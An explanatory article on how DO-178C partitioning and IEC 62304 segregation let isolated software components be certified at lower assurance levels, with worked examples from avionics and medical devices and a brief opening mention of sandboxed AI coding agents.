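# Isolating software components to justify a lower assurance level: DO-178C partitioning, IEC 62304 segregation and sandboxed AI code changes

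## Why sharing a computer raises a component's criticality

Software in an aircraft or a medical device can kill people when it fails, so the standards in both industries set how rigorously developers must build and test it according to the harm its failure could cause. When a minor program shares a computer with a vital one, a fault in the minor program may overwrite the vital one's memory or use up its processor time. Both must therefore meet the stricter standard unless the developer shows that the minor program cannot disturb the vital one. Aviation engineers call this separation partitioning, and medical-device engineers call it segregation. The hardware, operating-system core and configuration that enforce it form the isolation mechanism. Downgrading means giving a component a lower rating because it is isolated from more critical software.

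The same argument could now be used for AI coding agents, programs that write and change software with limited supervision. An agent can work inside a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and credentials it can reach. A team might then give the agent's changes a lighter human review, reasoning that the sandbox would contain any damage. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how the argument works in the two fields where regulators already accept it.

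### The two rating schemes

DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) is the main document by which the American, European and Canadian authorities approve software in commercial aircraft. Two industry bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, completed it in 2011. Before applying it, engineers assess the safety of the whole system and work out what would happen if each function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet, such as tracing source code back to a written requirement. Rapita Systems, a supplier of avionics testing tools, summarises the levels as follows.

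| Software level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As Level B, plus every condition shown to affect its decision independently, and a check of the binary against the source |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As Level C, plus every decision taken each possible way |
| C | Major | 62 | As Level D, plus every statement executed, tests with abnormal inputs, and checks of how components pass data and control |
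| D | Minor | 26 | Every requirement tested |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

To see what the Level A coverage rule adds, suppose a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At Level B, it is enough to test the decision with the warning on and with it off. At Level A, the tests must also show that altitude alone can change the result, and that wheel position alone can too. The number of objectives also falls unevenly between levels, by nine from Level A to Level C and by 36 from C to D.

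IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, has three software safety classes, from A to C. Class C is the most severe, the reverse of DO-178C's lettering. The current definitions come from *Medical device software* (2015), an International Electrotechnical Commission amendment to the 2006 first edition. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the resulting risk is acceptable once safeguards outside the software are taken into account. If the risk remains unacceptable, the software is in class B when the possible harm is less than serious injury, and in class C when it is serious injury or death.

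Johner Institute, a medical-device regulation consultancy, gives ventilator control as a typical class C case and notes that unclassified software also counts as class C. For class A, manufacturers document the requirements, the system tests and the release. Class B adds the architecture and fuller verification, and class C adds the detailed design.

This scheme may soon change, though the three classes apply until the new edition is published. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces class A with Level I, and classes B and C with Level II. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gives 22 May 2026 as the start of the final-draft stage and late 2026 or after as the expected publication date.

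### Why the highest rating spreads

*Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) uses the autopilot to show why a harmless component can take on the rating of a dangerous one. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA when DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was in force. The highest level in DO-178B was also A.

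An autopilot malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, so the autopilot's software is likely to need Level A. Suppose the designers add a routine that continuously tests the equipment while it runs. If this self-test stops, the autopilot still flies the aircraft, so the routine's own function justifies only a low level. But if the two share memory and a processor with no barrier between them, a stray write in the self-test can alter the numbers the autopilot uses to steer. The worst result of a fault in the self-test is then an autopilot malfunction, so the self-test also needs Level A.

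Rushby pointed out that the extra work discourages designers from including anything the function does not strictly need. They may leave out features such as self-tests and advisory messages to the pilot, even though these could make the aircraft safer.

The rule follows from what a level measures, which is how much evidence a developer has that the software is right, in proportion to the consequences of failure. If a fault can pass from a Level C component to a Level A one, developers can no longer judge from the work on the Level A code how likely the function is to fail. Rushby made the point in terms of independence. Certification permits a design in which two failures together would be catastrophic, provided that each is improbable and they occur independently. A design fault in the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, is serious but survivable while everything else works. If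 the same fault can also disable the automatic landing function, the failures are not independent and the calculation behind the approval is wrong.

Sharing a processor can be dangerous even if designers allow it only when the aircraft could survive losing both functions to a broken processor. Rushby gave two reasons. A broken processor usually stops a function, whereas a fault that spreads from one program to another may make a function do the wrong thing, which is often worse. Functions also share things that are less visible than processors. Two functions on separate processors may still depend on one data bus, and the designers may overlook it.

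The problem remains when the components have the same level, so partitioning is useful even where it doesn't justify a lower level for any of them. Rushby advised partitioning even between Level A functions, which some engineers had suggested could share resources without it because all of the code had met the strictest requirements. It is much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job, and a fault that damages another program may leave the faulty one running normally.

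IEC 62304 has a similar default for software items, its term for any identifiable part of a program, from the whole system down to the smallest unit. When a manufacturer applies the standard to a group of items, it must use the processes required for the highest-classified item in the group, unless it records a rationale for a lower classification. According to Johner Institute, the highest class of any item also determines the class of the whole software system, even where other items keep a lower class.

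### Three routes of harm

A faulty component can damage its neighbours by corrupting their memory or devices, by taking their processor time, or by sending them wrong data through an interface they are meant to use. An isolation mechanism can block corruption and loss of time, but the component that receives wrong data has to handle it.

**Memory and devices.** A program with a faulty address calculation can write outside its own area and change another program's code or data. Most modern processors also reach devices through memory addresses, so the same mistake can send a command to an actuator. The usual defence is a memory management unit, hardware that checks each access against a table. The kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the machine, sets up the table so that programs in different partitions cannot write to each other's memory. However, some devices copy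 large blocks of data straight to and from memory, and on certain designs these transfers bypass the memory management unit. A faulty program could then make a storage device overwrite memory that the program cannot write to itself. Rushby suggested restricting the addresses that such a device can generate, for example by hard-wiring some of its address lines.

**Processor time.** A program may enter an endless loop, or a calculation may take longer than its allotted time for certain inputs. In an aircraft, a late result can be as bad as a wrong one, because control software must often read its sensors or move its actuators within a millisecond of a set time. The kernel therefore starts a timer when it gives a partition the processor, and takes the processor back when the time is up. The timer is not enough on its own, because the interrupted program may have locked a device that others need,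 and if the kernel breaks the lock, it may find the device in an inconsistent state. Rushby concluded that partitions should not share such devices directly, and that a separate partition should own each device and manage it so that no client can disrupt the service to another.

Few aircraft functions work entirely alone, so partitioning has to let intended messages through. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) argues that, once partitioning is in place, a faulty component can affect healthy ones only by supplying bad data or by doing its own job incorrectly. The isolation mechanism can restrict which partitions may send to which, but it cannot distinguish a true airspeed from a false one, so the receiver has to check. For example, software for a thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, may use readings from the engine controller. It needs some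 test of whether those readings are intact and recent, and a safe action to take when they are not. If the data arrives through a shared area of memory, the reverser software's developers must assume that the sender can write anything, anywhere in that area, whenever it is running.

A sensor reading that was correct when taken can become too old to use. If an oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range each second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, an exact reading stays accurate enough for half a second. Rushby favoured a scheme by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender attaches this expiry time to the reading, so the receiver does not need to know how quickly the oil temperature can change. A faulty sender can attach the wrong expiry time, so the receiver may still need its own check.

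A badly designed data interface can also bring back the timing problem. If a healthy program waits for the receiver to acknowledge each message, it will stop when the receiver fails. Rushby therefore argued that no component should let another control its progress.

Isolation cannot lower the assurance level that a component needs because of its own output. Suppose a Level A function has a single source of airspeed and cannot detect a false value. An error in the program that supplies the airspeed could then lead directly to a catastrophe, so that program needs Level A however well it is isolated.

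### One computer per function, or one for many

Aircraft designers long avoided most of these problems by giving each function its own computer. In this federated architecture, the autopilot and flight management system run on separate machines and exchange messages. Rushby (2011) observed in *Composing Safe Systems* that a faulty autopilot in such an aircraft might send bad data to the flight management system but could not destroy that system's ability to calculate or communicate. Physical separation prevents one function from corrupting another's memory or taking its processor time, so only the data they exchange needs checking.

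Giving each function its own computer is expensive, though. Critical functions need duplicate hardware in case a unit breaks, and in 1999 Rushby gave the typical numbers as four or more sets for the primary flight controls, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. The major functions of a large airliner could contain as many as 50 processors, and every computer adds weight and needs its own power supply, cooling and maintenance. Despite all this hardware, one broken processor could ground an aircraft, because a working processor in another function could not take over its work.

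Rushby also saw a safety problem in separating the autothrottle from the autopilot. The autothrottle managed thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, but a change in either affects the other, so the two systems could work against each other. He attributed some of the confusing modes that pilots had to deal with to this division, which he thought was largely a historical accident.

In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share one computing platform, so the aircraft needs fewer computers and a spare processor can serve any function that lacks one. But the functions lose the protection that separate computers gave them. Designers have to build equivalent protection in hardware and software, then produce evidence that it works. The isolation mechanism must be rated at least as high as the most critical function on the platform. Its configuration, which specifies what runs in each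 partition and which partitions may communicate, can also be large. Rushby put it at many megabytes of data for one IMA system.

### An invented example

Made-up figures show what a developer stands to gain. Suppose a computer runs 20,000 lines of flight-control code at Level A and 60,000 lines of other code that would need only Level C on a machine of its own. Without partitioning, all 80,000 lines must meet Level A. Now the developer adds a 3,000-line kernel that keeps the two apart. The kernel must meet Level A, because a fault in it could let a Level C fault through. The code held to Level A is then

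20,000 + 3,000 = 23,000 lines,

and the other 60,000 stay at Level C. That is 57,000 fewer lines at Level A, a reduction of 71%, although the computer now runs 83,000 lines in all. The saving equals the lower-level code minus the kernel, so it depends on having plenty of the former. With only 2,000 lines of Level C code, the kernel would increase the Level A total by 1,000.

The 71% overstates the saving in work. Level C software must still meet 62 of the 71 objectives, so on those 60,000 lines the developer mainly avoids the most demanding test coverage. If the same code qualified for Level D, it would have to meet only 26. The 23,000 lines are also a minimum, because any code the flight controls need to check data from the Level C side is Level A too. A line count also leaves out the hardware, the configuration and the evidence that the isolation holds. A developer can, however, spread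 the kernel's cost over several products. But if the certification authority does not accept the evidence for the kernel, the 60,000 lines go back to Level A, and the developer must bring 83,000 lines up to that level instead of 80,000.

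## What aviation authorities require before a software level is lowered

Section 2.4.1 of DO-178C sets five conditions that partitioning must meet before it can justify a lower level. DO-178B had the same material in section 2.3.1, so older papers cite that number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compared the two versions for its engineers in the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). It found that the newer text adds no requirements but is clearer and extends partitioning to components that run on different hardware.

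### The five conditions

A component must not contaminate another component's code, input and output, or stored data. The memory management unit provides most of this protection. According to an FAA research report on commercial real-time operating systems, written while DO-178B was in force, the unit can mark an area of memory as execute-only, so that ordinary programs can run the code there but cannot overwrite it. The unit also protects input and output where programs reach devices through memory addresses.

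A component may use the shared processor only during its scheduled period. The timer that ends each partition's turn goes most of the way, but interrupts can get round it. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor stop its current program and run some code for the device. If the device serves one partition and the signal arrives during another's turn, the running partition loses the time. Suppose the flight controls have a turn of 5 milliseconds, and a device that they do not use interrupts every half-millisecond for 20 microseconds. The flight controls then lose

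10 × 20 = 200 microseconds,

or 4% of their turn. Developers can avoid the loss by having programs check their devices at intervals instead of waiting for a signal. Otherwise they have to allow for it when they calculate the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest that a piece of software can take to run. The FAA report also warned against letting an application set the clock, because it could then give itself more time.

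When hardware serves only one software component, a failure of that hardware must not harm the other components. If a cabin-temperature sensor jams and sends interrupts constantly, the temperature display may stop working, but the flight controls must keep their share of processor time. The designers might have the kernel ignore the sensor after a set number of interrupts.

The software that provides the partitioning must have at least the level of the most critical component it separates. This requirement covers the kernel and the board support package, which adapts an operating system to a particular computer. Both run with full control of the machine, so a fault in either could undo the protection. The FAA report also called for assurance evidence on the program that turns the configuration into memory tables. Designers can limit how much code the requirement covers. Rushby, in workshop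 slides titled *Partitioning and Protection*, compared a conventional operating system that serves every partition with a design that gives each partition its own operating-system services. In the second design, the partitions share only a small kernel, so developers have to trust less software.

Finally, the engineers who assess system safety must examine any hardware that provides partitioning, since a memory management unit or a timer has no software level. They may have to judge a part that nobody has checked completely, because designers often use commercial processors, and earlier FAA research on commercial electronics concluded that complete verification of a complex component is very difficult at best and may be impossible.

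### Confirming that the partitions hold

DO-178C also has an objective that the developer confirm the integrity of the partitioning, as part of the software architecture reviews and analyses (section 6.3.3). *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA by two NASA researchers, includes this objective in its account of Level D. Level D is the lowest level with any objectives, so the check applies to partitioned software from Level D up to Level A.

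Besides checking partitioning integrity, Level D developers have few duties that concern the inside of a program. DO-178C removed their objectives to develop detailed requirements and source code, but they must still define an architecture, which determines the partitioning. The integrity check is worth keeping at Level D because these programs are tested less than those at higher levels, so they are a likely source of the faults that the partitions must stop.

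The wording of DO-178B left some readers unsure whether it tolerated breaches of partitioning. The FAA lists a correction to that wording among the changes in DO-178C, so a developer cannot argue that occasional breaches are acceptable.

The developer records the findings of the reviews, analyses and tests in the Software Verification Results. The developer must also enter any discrepancy in the problem-reporting system, with enough detail for others to judge its effect on safety.

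Section 6.3.3 now also covers erroneous data, which partitioning cannot stop. When a component receives data from another with a lower software level, reviewers must confirm that the receiving component can protect itself from erroneous inputs. The FAA tells its engineers to look for this check in the developer's review procedures and to judge during their own project reviews whether the protection is adequate.

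Under DO-178C, developers may confirm integrity through activities other than those it describes if the certification authority agrees. Much of the practical advice on partitioning therefore comes from other documents.

### How a partitioning analysis works

The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of specialists from several countries' authorities, addressed partitioning in its CAST-2 paper. According to Rushby's summary, the concern is whether components are protected from each other's actions, and partitioning is only one way to protect them. A component is strictly protected from a neighbour if nothing the neighbour does affects its operation, and safely protected if nothing the neighbour does affects its safety properties.

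In the earlier interrupt example, the flight controls lose 200 microseconds to another partition's device, so they are not strictly protected. If they normally finish with 500 microseconds to spare, they still meet every deadline and are safely protected. But this weaker claim depends on the details of the protected program. If a new version of the flight controls needs 400 microseconds more, it has only 100 to spare, less than the 200 it loses, so it is no longer safely protected even though the partitioning hasn't changed.

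Rushby also gave two benchmarks for a whole system. The first is an ideal in which each partition has its own processor and dedicated lines to the others. He thought this useful as a mental picture but asked how anyone would test an application against it. The second, proposed by the avionics company Rockwell Collins, is that the software in other partitions must not affect a partition's behaviour or performance. A developer can test an application against this by running it beside empty or dummy partitions. Formal proofs of isolation use mathematical versions of the same idea.

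For the analysis, developers list everything the partitions share and work out how a fault could cross through each item. They then name the protection against each fault and verify that it works. In the FAA research handbook *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration*, Jim Krodel and George Romanski (2008) advised starting from the hazards in the system safety assessment. The list of shared memory should include caches, queues and processor registers as well as main memory. Developers also need to consider scheduling, communications, interrupts and the effects of hardware failures.

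After choosing the protections, the developers return to the safety engineers, who check that each protection deals with its hazard and does not create another. They also trace which components depend on each shared resource, to see whether one failure could disable several functions at once. If so, they may have to forbid some configurations.

The FAA report advised telling an application's developers about faults that the operating system cannot prevent. It gave the example of a program overrunning its stack, an area of memory that grows and shrinks as the program runs. Some operating systems put a forbidden area at the end of the stack, so that a program that runs into it triggers an error. But a program that claims a block larger than the forbidden area can write past it without triggering an error. The application's developers therefore have to work out the largest stack their program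 can need.

### A worked example: main memory

Suppose a computer's memory is divided into 100 pages, the smallest blocks that the memory management unit controls. The Level A flight controls have pages 1 to 40, a Level D maintenance program has pages 41 to 90, and the kernel has the rest. The analysis must show that the maintenance program cannot alter page 20, where the flight controls keep their steering data. The protections below come mainly from the FAA report, and the tests are illustrations.

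| How page 20 could change | Protection | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| The maintenance program writes to the wrong address | The memory management unit rejects pages outside the program's table | Run a test program that attempts forbidden writes |
| The maintenance program alters its own table | Only code in the processor's privileged mode can change the tables | Attempt the change from an ordinary program |
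| The maintenance program enters privileged mode | Ordinary programs cannot change the processor's mode | Attempt the change, and review every kernel service the program can call |
| The kernel builds the tables wrongly | An independent tool compares the tables with the configuration | Run the tool on the finished tables, and plant errors to see if it finds them |
| The kernel changes the tables later | The tables stay fixed once the applications start | Review all the code that can write to the tables |
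| A storage device copies data over page 20 | Hardware limits the addresses that the device can reach | Command a transfer to a forbidden address |

The comparison tool must not share code with the program that builds the tables, or one mistake could affect both. Even then, the tool can only find differences between the tables and the configuration. If an engineer mistakenly assigns pages 40 to 90 to the maintenance program, the kernel builds tables that match that configuration, and the tool finds no difference. The FAA report therefore suggested that the tool also check for overlapping memory, which would show that page 40 is assigned twice.

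A different mistake would pass both checks. If the engineer gives the flight controls pages 1 to 39 and the maintenance program pages 40 to 90, the flight controls are one page short, but the tables match the configuration and no pages overlap. Somebody has to compare the configuration with what each program needs to find this mistake.

Correct memory tables can also become corrupted in flight. DO-178C introduced the term "single event upset", which usually means that radiation has flipped a bit in memory. If that bit is in a memory table, the maintenance program could gain write access to page 20 even though the software has no fault. The kernel might guard against this by checking the stored tables periodically.

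All these precautions concern memory. A certified helicopter system also relied on a memory management unit and a privileged mode, but any such system needs a similar analysis for processor time, caches and each shared device, because a resource left out of the analysis gets no protection.

### Platforms with several suppliers

A company that builds a whole system can do this analysis itself. In IMA, however, one company may supply the computer, another the operating system and several others the applications. DO-178B was written on the assumption that each function would have its own computer, so it gives no specific guidance for this arrangement. DO-297 (*Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development Guidance and Certification Considerations*) divides the work among named roles.

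Krodel and Romanski described each role. The platform supplier provides the computer and its core software, and must make every shared part meet the level required for the most severe failure that could occur on the platform. If the supplier does not know which applications the platform will run, it has to assume their levels. It cannot assess hazards to the aircraft, because a platform without applications performs no aircraft function. It can list how the platform might fail, such as by overheating, and document the platform's limits.

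DO-297 includes the operating-system supplier in the platform role and makes it responsible for protecting shared memory, processor time and devices. Application suppliers assess the safety of their own functions, using the platform's list of possible failures. The system integrator then combines the parts and checks that each supplier's assumptions hold in the finished system.

These assumptions need care because the system can fail even when every company does its own work correctly. Suppose the operating-system supplier promises that partition switches will take no more than 100 microseconds, provided that the computer has no more than eight devices. If an application supplier relies on that promise and the integrator adds a ninth device, the application may miss a deadline even though its code and the operating system both meet their specifications.

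To catch such problems early, integrators build the system in stages. They put the operating system on the hardware, add one application, and then run several applications together. Later they combine several platforms and install the result in the aircraft. A problem that appears at one stage can undo work from an earlier one. Krodel and Romanski thought a small breach of the operating system's limits might be simple to correct, while an ignored assumption might require a harder design change. A scheduling fault in the operating system itself could cancel the operating system's earlier acceptance.

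That earlier acceptance may be partial. An operating-system supplier cannot show that its product meets the requirements of an aircraft it has never seen, so it states which DO-178B objectives it has met and what the integrator must do to meet the others. It also gives the integrator its list of unsolved problems. The companies probably use different systems to track problems, so they have to agree on how they will tell each other about the faults they find.

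### Why ARINC 653 does not prove isolation

Many suppliers design their operating systems to ARINC 653, a standard that specifies the calls applications make to a partitioned operating system and how partitions take turns. The schedule repeats in a cycle called the major time frame, and a configuration table gives each partition one or more slots in it. In a 50-millisecond frame, the flight controls might run for 10 milliseconds at the start and another 10 halfway through, which leaves 30 for everything else. The standard also lists errors that the system must detect and handle.

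A common interface makes it easier for developers to move an application between operating systems. However, Rapita Systems points out that ARINC 653 defines the interfaces and functions of partitioning, not its assurance. An operating system can handle every call correctly even if two partitions' memory tables overlap by a page or a device driver keeps running into another partition's time slot.

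Suppliers' designs can differ greatly behind the same interface, according to the FAA report. A supplier may use a single scheduler for partitions and the tasks inside them, or separate schedulers. It may place part of the operating system inside each partition, where it has limited privileges, or run all of it in privileged mode. A fault in the scheduler for one partition's tasks could do wider damage if that scheduler runs in privileged mode.

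The designs can even implement the same call differently. ARINC 653 lets an application request a certain amount of stack memory when it creates a task. Some operating systems provide that amount, while others ignore the request and use the amount in the configuration table. An application that ran correctly on the first kind of system could run out of memory on the other. The report concluded that certification authorities need to thoroughly review each supplier's approach, especially because some suppliers had considered reverse-engineering existing products to make them comply with ARINC 653.

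### Which documents have official standing

The authorities formally recognised DO-178C in 2013, and it is still in use. CAST papers have a weaker status. CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (CAST-32A, 2016) carries a notice that it is not official policy or guidance from any authority and that developers should discuss it with their own authority before using it. According to Rapita Systems, AC 20-193 in the United States and AMC 20-193 in Europe have since superseded that paper. CAST-2 is older and refers to section 2.3.1 of DO-178B, so anyone using its definitions today has to apply them to section 2.4.1 of DO-178C.

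The two FAA research reports are not policy either, and both predate DO-178C. DO-297 and ARINC 653 were written with single-core processors in mind, so neither is enough for a multicore computer. It is safest for a developer to agree on the method of analysis with the certification authority at the planning stage, because the authority may otherwise refuse to give credit for the work.

### What the lower level rests on

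DO-178C lists what developers must show, but it seldom explains why that is enough. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the missing argument as an assurance case, which states a claim, the premises that support it and the reason those premises are sufficient. They kept to the wording of DO-178C and avoided guessing at its writers' reasons. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed the work at several stages.

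The main claim in this account of Level D is that the software performs its function at an acceptable level of safety. The claim depends on two premises, that the software's requirements correctly reflect those of the whole system and that the finished program satisfies the software's requirements. Partitioning integrity supports the second premise. The rest of its support comes from the program's behaviour with normal and abnormal inputs, its compatibility with the computer, and the correctness of its configuration data.

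This argument takes the software level as given. Separate safety engineers assign that level, and Holloway and Graydon considered what would happen if the engineers assigned Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe. Even if the developers met every Level D objective, they would be more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them than if they had worked to Level A. The same problem arises when partitioning fails. The safety engineers chose Level D because they believed the component could not interfere with other components. If it can, the level was wrong from the start, and little in the Level D work except the integrity check is likely to reveal the mistake.

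The argument also moves from correctness to safety, a step Holloway and Graydon accepted only on the assumption that the requirements include everything needed for safety. If no requirement limits how long a display program may delay the flight controls, a kernel that allows a dangerous delay could still satisfy all of its requirements. The list of shared resources in a partitioning analysis can be incomplete in the same way. DO-178C relies on the developer's records being complete, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete.

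Holloway and Graydon also had trouble finding reasons for individual objectives. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but its members often disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each should apply to. A developer who moves a component from Level A to Level C avoids nine objectives. Isolation may justify accepting less evidence about that component, but there is no agreed explanation of why those nine are the ones to drop. Holloway and Graydon suspected that the lack of stated reasons helps to explain why developers report different treatment from different assessors.

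Relying on a separate safety process may become harder. Holloway and Graydon thought that safety assessment and software development might need a closer relationship as software takes over more functions and has more connections with the rest of the aircraft. A safety engineer who assigns levels early in a project has to predict how components will interact, and shared computers make that prediction harder.

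Holloway and Graydon found the overall argument reasonable, provided that its assumptions hold. They doubted that anyone could judge the detailed arguments without records from an actual project, and they thought this was a good reason for the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. A partitioning kernel's success in one aircraft therefore cannot by itself justify a lower software level in another. The developer has to show that the evidence still applies to the new hardware, configuration and applications.

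## What medical-device reviewers require before a safety class is lowered

IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer choose how to separate its software items, whereas DO-178C sets five conditions for partitioning. The manufacturer writes down why the separation is good enough, and a reviewer decides whether to accept the argument. In Europe the reviewer is usually a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products before they go on sale. In the United States it is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

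### Lowering the class of one item

Under clause 4.3 of IEC 62304, each software item inherits the safety class of the system or larger item that contains it. To give an item a lower class, the manufacturer must document a rationale that explains what segregates the item from the rest of the software.

According to Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), the rationale must show that the item cannot contribute to hazards of the same severity, either by doing its own job badly or by disturbing a more critical item. Team-NB is an association of European notified bodies. Engineers from device manufacturers and a German testing institute drafted the document, and several notified bodies reviewed it. It predates the 2015 amendment, which changed the rules for whole systems more than the rule for items.

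A manufacturer must assign its software a safety class but doesn't have to divide the software. Team-NB accepts a single class for the whole system.

Figure B.1 of the standard shows the rule applied to a class C system divided into items X and Y, with Y divided again into W and Z. The figure does not name a device, so the table uses the example of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate.

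| Software | Possible job in a pump | Worst harm from a fault | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Everything below | Death or serious injury | C |
| Item X | Records hours of use for the service engineer | None | A |
| Item Y | Contains W and Z | Death or serious injury | C |
| Item W, inside Y | Reminds the nurse to change a dressing | Minor injury | B |
| Item Z, inside Y | Controls the flow of the drug | Death or serious injury | C |

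These classes depend on two boundaries, one between X and Y and one between W and Z. If a fault in W could change the drug flow, W would need class C, but X could stay in class A. X would need class C if it could disturb the drug flow, and class B if it could disturb only the dressing reminder.

*Verification of Medical Device Software in Compliance with IEC 62304:2006*, a paper from the testing-tool supplier LDRA, says that no segregated item should be able to affect another negatively. Classification requires protection in only one direction. The software that keeps the service record must not be able to interfere with the drug control, but the reverse is acceptable because a drug-control fault that spoils the service record injures nobody.

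In LDRA's summary of the 2006 text, moving an item from class C to class B removes a planning requirement, the segregation clause, the detailed design of each unit, and extra acceptance criteria for units, including fault handling and checks for memory overflow. A manufacturer that downgrades an item can therefore skip some of the checks that would find the faults most likely to cross a boundary, which makes the boundary more important.

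Lowering the class also leaves less documentation. One manufacturer asked how it could test a class B unit against a detailed design it was not required to write. Team-NB replied that the design exists in the minds of the developers and testers, and that a pass or fail for each item is a sufficient record. A reviewer who later doubts the segregation will therefore find little else on record about how the item behaves.

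### Lowering the class of the whole system

Segregating X, W and Z leaves the pump's software system in class C, because the system still contains Z. To lower the system's own class, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk with a measure outside the software.

Under the 2006 text of IEC 62304, only hardware controls could lower the safety class, and only by one step. Team-NB did not accept training, warnings in the manual, a doctor's review of the result, or a separate protective system that contained its own software. The 2015 amendment removed these limits. A note to the amended clause lists hardware, an independent software system, health-care procedures and other means as possible external controls.

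Suppose software moves a patient table and could crush someone against an X-ray machine, so the designers add a mechanical stop that always leaves enough room for the patient. Under the 2006 rule, the software could drop from class C to class B. Under the amended rule, it drops directly to class A if the remaining risk is acceptable.

Johner Institute gives similar examples, such as a motor that physically cannot exceed a safe speed. Others are a second software system on its own hardware that checks the first one's results and intervenes, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. The manufacturer must show that each control works, which for a human check usually means a usability test. The institute's advice is not entirely consistent, because its article on segregation says that lowering the class of a whole system requires independent hardware. A manufacturer that relies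 on a nurse or doctor to catch errors should therefore settle early with its reviewer whether that check is enough.

A monitor inside the same software system can reduce risk, but according to the Johner Institute it cannot justify a lower safety class. Otherwise, a manufacturer might lower the class of an entire system by adding a few lines of checking code that would crash with the rest of the system.

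Using software as an external check shifts some of the work to that software. Under clause 7.2.2, software that controls a risk takes the safety class set by the harm it prevents. If a small protective computer allows a large control program to drop from class C to class A, the protective computer's software must meet class C. The manufacturer saves work if the protective software is much smaller than the control program, as with the kernel in an aircraft computer.

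A good test record doesn't lower the software's safety class, because the manufacturer must assume when assigning the class that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. The manufacturer can still take into account that a mechanical stop is unlikely to break.

Some software may have dropped a class because the standard's wording changed. The 2006 definition of serious injury covered injuries that software caused "directly or indirectly". A manufacturer complained to Team-NB that auditors used the word "indirectly" to put most diagnostic software in class C. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) deleted the phrase, but the standard's introduction still tells manufacturers to consider indirect causes, such as misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment.

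### Segregation that the device needs for safety

Clause 5.3.5, which applies only to class C, covers segregation that controls a risk, whether or not it lowers any item's class. As Johner Institute quotes the clause, the manufacturer must identify any segregation between items "that is necessary for risk control" and state how to ensure that the segregation is effective.

Suppose the pump has a limiter that stops the flow if the control program requests too much of the drug. Both items are in class C, so there is no lower class to justify. But the manufacturer must still identify the boundary between them and explain why it will hold, because a fault in the control program that also disabled the limiter would remove the protection just when the patient needs it. Rushby advises partitioning Level A functions from each other for a similar reason.

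Clause 4.3 can also require a rationale where clause 5.3.5 does not apply. If a class B system contains a class A item, the manufacturer has to explain the segregation to justify the lower class, even though no class C requirement applies.

IEC 62304 leaves the method of segregation open. A note in the 2006 text gave separate processors with no shared resources as an example, which led some readers to think that segregation required separate hardware. According to LDRA, the 2015 amendment permits both physical separation and separation in software.

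### Processors, processes and modules

Manufacturers mostly choose between three arrangements, and each leaves different faults for the rationale to deal with.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processors, each with its own memory | Memory corruption, loss of processor time, one crash stopping both items | Bad data sent over the link, a failure of shared power or devices |
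| Separate processes on one processor, with memory protection | Direct writes to the other item's memory, many crashes spreading | A fault in the operating system, exhausted memory or processor time, bad data |
| Separate modules in one program | Ordinary code using another module's variables by mistake | Stray memory writes, a crash or standstill of the whole program, bad data |

According to the Johner Institute, a software item with its own processor and memory is usually segregated enough. A manufacturer can avoid most of the argument for segregation by treating such an item as a separate software system with its own safety class. The institute also accepts segregation by a processor or operating system that keeps processes independent and prevents them from affecting each other's memory.

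Segregation is harder to justify between modules within one program. Programming languages let developers hide a module's variables from the rest of the program, but these boundaries exist mainly in the source code, and a stray write at run time can bypass them. They also don't protect against a crash of the whole program. Johner Institute advises starting from the risk that the segregation is meant to control. If the risk is a deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for the other, a separate process on the same processor may be enough, provided that it can detect the deadlock and respond. If the risk is that the operating system runs out of memory and the device stops, dividing the program into modules will not help.

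Team-NB is less strict about processes, and says that separate operating-system processes are an appropriate way to segregate class C items from other items in most cases. It recommends that each class C unit reserve the resources it needs at startup so that another program cannot take them later. To ensure the critical process gets enough processor time, it suggests giving that process a higher priority or adding processors.

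Scheduling by priority gives weaker protection than the fixed time slots used in aircraft. An operating system runs a high-priority process first when it is ready, but that process may be waiting for a device that a low-priority process has locked. A manufacturer relying on priorities therefore has to examine every shared device and lock, much as an aircraft developer does in a partitioning analysis.

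Medical-device rules differ most from aviation rules in how they treat the operating system. DO-178C requires partitioning software to meet at least the assurance level of the most critical component it separates. IEC 62304 treats a general-purpose operating system as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), meaning existing software that was not developed for the medical device or that lacks adequate development records. According to Team-NB, the standard makes no assumptions about how the supplier developed it. The device manufacturer specifies what the operating system must do, tests whether it does so and monitors its known faults. Segregation in a class C device can therefore depend on an operating system whose development the manufacturer never saw, which makes the tests and the design around it more important.

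### The dose check that a crash defeats

Johner Institute gives an example of two components that are segregated against one fault but not another. One component calculates a radiation dose, and a second checks the value before accepting it. If the calculation is wrong, the second component can reject the result, so the two are sufficiently segregated for this fault. They are not sufficiently segregated if the first component can send a value that crashes the second, for example through a buffer overflow.

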